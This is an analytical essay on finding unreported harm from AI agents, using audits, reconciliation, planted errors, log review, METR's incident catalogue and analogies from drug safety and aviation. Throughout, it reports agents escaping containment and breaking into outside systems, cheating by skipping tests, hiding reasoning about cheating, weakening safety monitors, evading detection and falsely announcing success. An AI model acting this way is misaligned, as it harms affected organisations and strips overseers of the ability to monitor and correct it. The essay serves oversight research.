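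Databases can misrecord even widely covered events. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor in which AI writes and labels the entries. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* mentions breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, but labels the event a "hazard" because no direct harm had occurred. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* labels the wiki edits an "incident" with actual harm. Anyone counting only incidents would include the spam on a mostly dormant wiki and leave out the breaches. The wiki entry also gives a start date of May 2023, apparently three years too early, which would make a detection lag of days or weeks look like one of years.

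### Is official oversight skewed?

The break-in at Hugging Face drew a strong official response. By mid-October 2026, according to The Next Web, the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

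Laban and colleagues found that all 19 models they tested damaged documents, but no comparable response seems to have followed. Yet small errors could together cost more than a break-in. If agents edited 10 million business documents a day and one edit in 1,000 did $20 of damage, the loss would be $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year.

This contrast doesn't prove that officials are biased. Breaking into a company's computers may be a crime, and Hugging Face was a victim who could complain. Laban and colleagues ran a benchmark that nobody had relied on, so there was no case for a court to hear, and editing a document badly is usually a matter between a customer and a supplier. A fairer comparison would be between two failures that broke the same law and did similar harm, only one of which made the news.

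An older case provides better evidence that public concern can steer officials away from a known risk. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the agency concentrated on food and groundwater, which worried the public, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. Journalists, politicians and the public heard from the start about contaminated food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

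Public attention also affects what companies discuss. At a federal safety forum, operators discussed failures that the public had seen. According to Axios, a safety director at the robotaxi company Zoox called it "a huge learning opportunity" when some of its cars got stuck for ten minutes near police activity in Las Vegas. If an AI agent wasted ten minutes in an office, people elsewhere would rarely hear about it.

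### When attention uncovers quiet harm

A dramatic event can expose a fault that matters far more than the event. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the isolation failed for that many agents, the same weakness could have allowed a much worse attack. Officials were arguably responding to that weakness rather than to the damage at Hugging Face.

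Attention can also reveal harm that nobody had noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review it began because of Hugging Face, and the researchers who traced the German wiki posts were looking for similar cases. A television report about one school bus in Atlanta led Austin's school district to check its own recordings.

But people who search after a dramatic event tend to look for more events of the same kind. Neither OpenAI's review nor the search for rogue agents on public websites would have found a wrong figure in a ledger. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of people who manage land on flood plains, who seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those from recent floods.

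### Telling useful attention from bias

One way to judge whether an event deserves attention is to ask how much it should change people's minds about a fault they can't see. In the language of odds, a standard rule of probability gives

odds of a fault after the event = odds before × (chance of the event with the fault ÷ chance without it)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a developer's containment has a serious fault. If a break-in by hundreds of agents is 20 times as likely with such a fault as without one, the break-in raises the odds to 20 to 9, or a 69% chance. Suppose the regulator also sees a 10% chance that a robotaxi drives too fast near schools. A child who runs out from behind an SUV might be hit even if the car drives well. If the collision is only twice as likely with the fault, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or 18%. These numbers are invented,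 but they show why a regulator can learn less from an injury to a child than from a break-in that hurts nobody.

A benchmark in which every model damages documents should considerably change a customer's expectations, even though there is nothing to film. The tenth video of the same robotaxi fault adds little to the first nine, but may still bring another round of coverage. Public attention is biased to the extent that it follows footage rather than information. The stakes matter too, since an 18% chance of a fault near thousands of schools may well justify an investigation.

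Oversight also depends on what officials do after the first headlines. An investigation of the Santa Monica crash would be more useful if it covered how Waymo's cars drive past schools on mornings when no child runs out than if it only established whether this car could have stopped in time. A response can also do harm. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues point out that shutdown and startup are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

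## Looking for harm that nobody reports

A good objection to contrasting robotaxis with AI agents is that agents ought to be easier to observe, because they act only through software, which can record every step. Hugging Face's forensic analysis of the July break-in traced roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A pedestrian could not describe a passing robotaxi in that much detail.

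The objection is correct about actions. A complete log contains each instruction, command and reply, with the time. But it doesn't show whether an action was right, which depends on facts kept somewhere else, or what happened afterwards outside the system:

| What the agent did | What the log shows | What shows whether it was right | Who knows what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told a customer that an order would arrive on Thursday | The email and when it went out | The warehouse's schedule | The customer, who may have turned down another supplier |
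| Paid a supplier $3,410 | The amount and the account | The invoice | The supplier |
| Rewrote a login page | Every changed line | A security review | Whoever breaks in |

A robotaxi's recordings capture more of the outcome than an AI agent's logs do. When the car hits a van, its sensors record the jolt alongside the steering commands, so the operator can search months of driving for jolts. A wrong ledger entry by an AI agent leaves no similar signal to search for.

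Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include that text. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote down a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Such text can expose a plan to cheat, but it won't reveal an honest mistake in the same way, because the agent didn't plan it. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can teach them to hide the behaviour, which would make the text less reliable as evidence.

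To find harm that nobody reports, then, somebody has to go looking, usually with information the log doesn't contain.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a company's agents complete 20,000 tasks a month. An auditor picks 400 at random, a fraction f of 0.02, and checks each against the original documents. If the auditor finds 12 errors, the estimated total is the number found divided by f:

12 / 0.02 = 600

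Another 400 tasks would have contained a few more errors or a few fewer. When errors are rare, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 times the square root of the number found, divided by f:

1.96 × √12 / 0.02 ≈ 340

The true total is therefore probably between 260 and 940. That range is wide, but complaints can't provide one. A task has the same chance of entering the sample whether or not anyone noticed a problem with it. The audit also lets us estimate how likely users are to detect an error, which we can't do from complaints alone. If users reported 30 errors that month, they were catching about 5% of all errors.

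Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. At six minutes each, 400 checks a month take 40 hours, and 1,600 take 160 hours, which is a full-time job. A company could instead combine four months of 400-check audits, but only if it hadn't changed the agent during that time.

A small sample will usually miss rare disasters. If three of the 20,000 tasks sent large sums to the wrong account, the sample of 400 has about a 6% chance of including any of them. Auditors can instead check every payment above a threshold such as $10,000 and 1% of everything else, then estimate the total errors by dividing the number found in each group by the fraction of that group checked. This works when auditors can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous, but a one-line change to a login page may not look dangerous.

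Random selection also helps with capture-recapture estimates because the auditor's list is no longer biased towards conspicuous errors, although the auditor still has to recognise each error.

### Comparing the work with an independent record

Reconciliation means comparing an agent's work with a record that the agent didn't make. Bookkeepers have long done this by matching each payment in the ledger to a line on the bank statement and investigating whatever is left over. Software can match every entry, so sampling is unnecessary. If 75 of 5,000 payments don't match and each takes ten minutes to investigate, that is 12.5 hours of work. Many of the 75 will be harmless, such as payments that hadn't cleared by the end of the month.

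The method detects only disagreements about information that both records contain. In the olive oil example, a bank statement couldn't expose the wrong quantity. Many purchasing departments also do a three-way match, which compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice. That would have caught the extra 1,000 cases if the software had taken the quantity from the delivery note itself. If the software had repeated the agent's faulty query, it would have got 6,000 and reported a match.

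The second record therefore has to be independent in practice. A company that lets one agent keep both records, or uses the same model for the work and the reconciliation, risks making the same mistake twice.

A lot of agent work has no second record to check it against. A bank keeps track of money for its own reasons, but nobody keeps a separate record of what a market research summary should have said. A company can create a second record by having someone else redo the task, but this roughly doubles the cost, and the company still has to work out who was right when the two versions differ.

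### Planting errors to test the checkers

The estimate of 600 errors assumed that the auditor recognised every error in the sample. To test this, the company can plant known errors among the tasks and count how many the auditor catches. Airports test security staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

If the auditor catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, and the estimate rises:

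12 / (0.02 × 0.6) = 1,000

With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 74%. That would put the total between about 800 and 1,300, before adding the margin of error from the sampling.

Planted errors can test both software and people. One planted error per check would have exposed all 67 empty checks in Wu's personal assistant. The method takes little effort, but somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them after the test, or the company will corrupt its own ledger. Planting them in a copy is safer, as long as the auditor can't tell which files are copies.

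People plant the errors they can think of, so the measured catch rate will be too high if real errors are subtler. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used real cases to test a monitor for detecting models that cheat in evaluations. Staff found examples of cheating by hand and measured how many the monitor missed. Those examples are more realistic than invented ones, but they leave out any cheating that staff failed to find. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

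### Re-reading old logs

OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in by reviewing records of old runs. This kind of review lets a company check logs from months ago using its current monitors and what it now knows to look for. It therefore works better than live monitoring for finding delayed harm, provided the logs still exist.

Most AI providers already have some of the tools needed to look for unreported harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe a layered system in which fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, and slower classifiers recheck whatever the filters flag. Periodic bulk reviews of logs can then reveal types of failure that the fast filters weren't built to detect.

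Reading everything carefully takes a lot of work, so reviewers look for clues about where to start. OpenAI has tried having AI judges find conversations in which the user became unhappier and then examine what the model had done. The model was roughly twice as likely to break the company's rules for its behavior in these conversations as in others. Users seemed unable to notice some of the violations.

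A user's unhappiness is a useful clue, but reviewers who read only the conversations where users became unhappy would miss most of the violations. Suppose users become unhappy in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 4% of those conversations contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. The 1,000 conversations contain 40 violations and the other 9,000 contain 180. A search based on unhappiness is particularly likely to miss false reports of success, because users who receive them usually leave satisfied.

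### Searching the public web

Outsiders can't read a company's logs, but agents sometimes leave traces on public websites, which is how volunteers found the agents' posts on the German wiki and other sites. *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by the non-profit research group Transluce, contained five such finds between 23 September and 14 October 2026. Several came from urlquery, a service that scans web addresses and publishes the results. In one case, someone's agents were using public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question in a well-known AI test. One of the agents had spread its code over 42 web addresses.

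Transluce labels that case and another of the five "Model and operator unknown". Searchers can see what happened on a public page but often can't tell whose agent did it, which is the reverse of the developer's position. In a third entry, Transluce names models from three developers that tried to get past checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency website, but it did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

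Other researchers search public posts about agents. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) describes a search that collected posts automatically, screened them with a language model, scored the promising ones in detail and removed duplicates. Of the 183,420 posts that passed the first screening, 698 separate incidents remained. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319 in six months, though some of that growth may reflect more people using agents and posting about them.

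Both kinds of search cost little money and can be done without anyone's permission. But agents doing office work leave nothing on the public web, and people can only post about misbehaviour they have noticed.

### METR's catalogue of misbehaving agents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR began the list for a report covering February and March 2026, and its latest published count is 44. The Decoder gave the same number in the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The cases came from these sources:

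| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

For the public cases, METR had an AI agent search documents, then included every incident that was described in enough detail. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

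METR scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the cases within each tier. For overreach, it considers how hard the same thing would have been for a human, and for deception, how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

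In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

That finding supports the argument from logs, but less strongly than it seems to, because an agent that had erased the evidence of what it did would have been much less likely to end up in the catalogue. OpenAI has also since described agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring.

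The catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave, because METR selected striking cases and doesn't know how many tasks they came from. Readers can't use it to rank developers either. Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents.

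The full number could be much larger. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, including attempts to escape test environments and get around monitors. Many of these would not qualify for METR's list. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, some attempts failed, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can also reach a large total even if its models rarely misbehave.

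Neither number includes honest mistakes. The agent that misnamed a filter and wrote 6,000 in the ledger was trying to do what the wholesaler wanted, so its error wouldn't belong in METR's catalogue even if METR had every log.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of the worst cases. They would rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it would suit a few serious incidents but not thousands of small errors.

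### Searching health records for side effects

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem. The drug company Merck sold a painkiller called Vioxx in the United States from 1999 to 2004, then withdrew it after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the country. Doctors could report suspected side effects, but heart attacks are common, so patients who had one and the doctors who treated them had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

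In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would search for such effects. The system, called Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and became a full system in 2016. Insurers and healthcare organisations put their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program. They run it and return mostly summary totals, so the FDA seldom needs to see information about individual patients.

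The search works because pharmacies record prescriptions and hospitals record heart attacks in order to get paid. The records therefore cover both the drug and the possible harm, even if neither the pharmacy nor the hospital suspects a connection.

Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, was an early test. The FDA soon received many more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the older alternative. But a quick search of the pilot system's records found that new users of warfarin went to hospital with bleeding about twice as often as new users of dabigatran. Doctors were probably more inclined to report bleeding when the drug was new. The search didn't adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, but a larger FDA study of older patients did in 2014. It found that dabigatran caused fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin, but more bleeding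 in the stomach and intestines.

A Sentinel for AI agents would need several things that don't exist yet. Companies seldom record which entries an agent made in a form that others could search. They have no shared codes for harm like the ones hospitals use for a heart attack. No system links an agent's action in one company to a loss in another, and no regulator has the authority to send companies the query.

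The closest equivalent to a hospital code may be the correcting entry, which bookkeepers make to reverse a mistake. Companies already record these. If ledgers also recorded whether an agent or a person made the original entry, many firms could run the same query and report what share of agents' entries, and what share of people's, were later reversed. The comparison would miss errors that nobody corrected. It could also be skewed if firms gave their agents the easier work, much as differences between patients could have skewed the first dabigatran search.

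### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares anything. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if that person reported it to NASA within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

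People in aviation now file around 100,000 reports a year with NASA, which says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports have led to warnings about confusing charts, runway markings and radio procedures. NASA warns users that the reports can't provide an accident rate, because reporting is voluntary.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. The two cases that companies gave METR anonymously are a small step towards one. A confidential channel for AI would also need a promise like the FAA's, because an employee who admits to approving an agent's bad payment without reading it might otherwise lose their job.

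Even with that protection, people can report only what they notice. Pilots usually know when they nearly hit a mountain, but an office worker may not know that an agent nearly paid a fraudster if the payment failed for an unrelated reason. The agent could file the report itself, but agents that falsely announce success would be unreliable at reporting their own near misses.

### Privacy, alerts and company boundaries

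Every method that relies on logs involves keeping and reading records of what people asked an agent to do. Sidhu and colleagues note that replacing names with codes doesn't fully protect users, because researchers have shown ways to identify them. Deleting logs early helps protect privacy, but it also makes it harder to find harm that takes months to surface.

A company can ease this conflict by recording fewer details about each task and keeping them for longer. The type of document, the date, the agent's version and a reference to the entry it made would take up little space and reveal little. In the bookkeeping example, these details would be enough to find all 5,400 credit notes that the agent entered as bills. They wouldn't explain why the agent made this mistake, so the company would still need some full logs from the period.

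A monitor that reads everything also produces more alerts than people can handle. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,090 alerts, of which 90 are real. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 840 hours, or a day's work for 105 people. With more than 99% of alerts false, staff will probably start to skim. If the company makes the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alerts, it will also miss some of the 90 harmful actions it now catches.

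Better monitors would help, but they have to keep up with the models they watch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Harm is hardest to find when it crosses from one organisation to another. AISI describes a model that faced an impossible task because staff had set up a test incorrectly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI had all the evidence because it was both the tester and the target. If the model had tried to get into another organisation's server, AISI would have had the log and the other organisation would have had the alert, as happened with OpenAI and Hugging Face. Companies could exchange alerts, but each would have to decide how much to reveal to a competitor or a stranger.

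When people download an open-weight model and run agents with it on their own computers, its developer has no logs to re-read. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting partly for this reason. It reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. It also cites University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, any logs of its actions would be on the infected computers.
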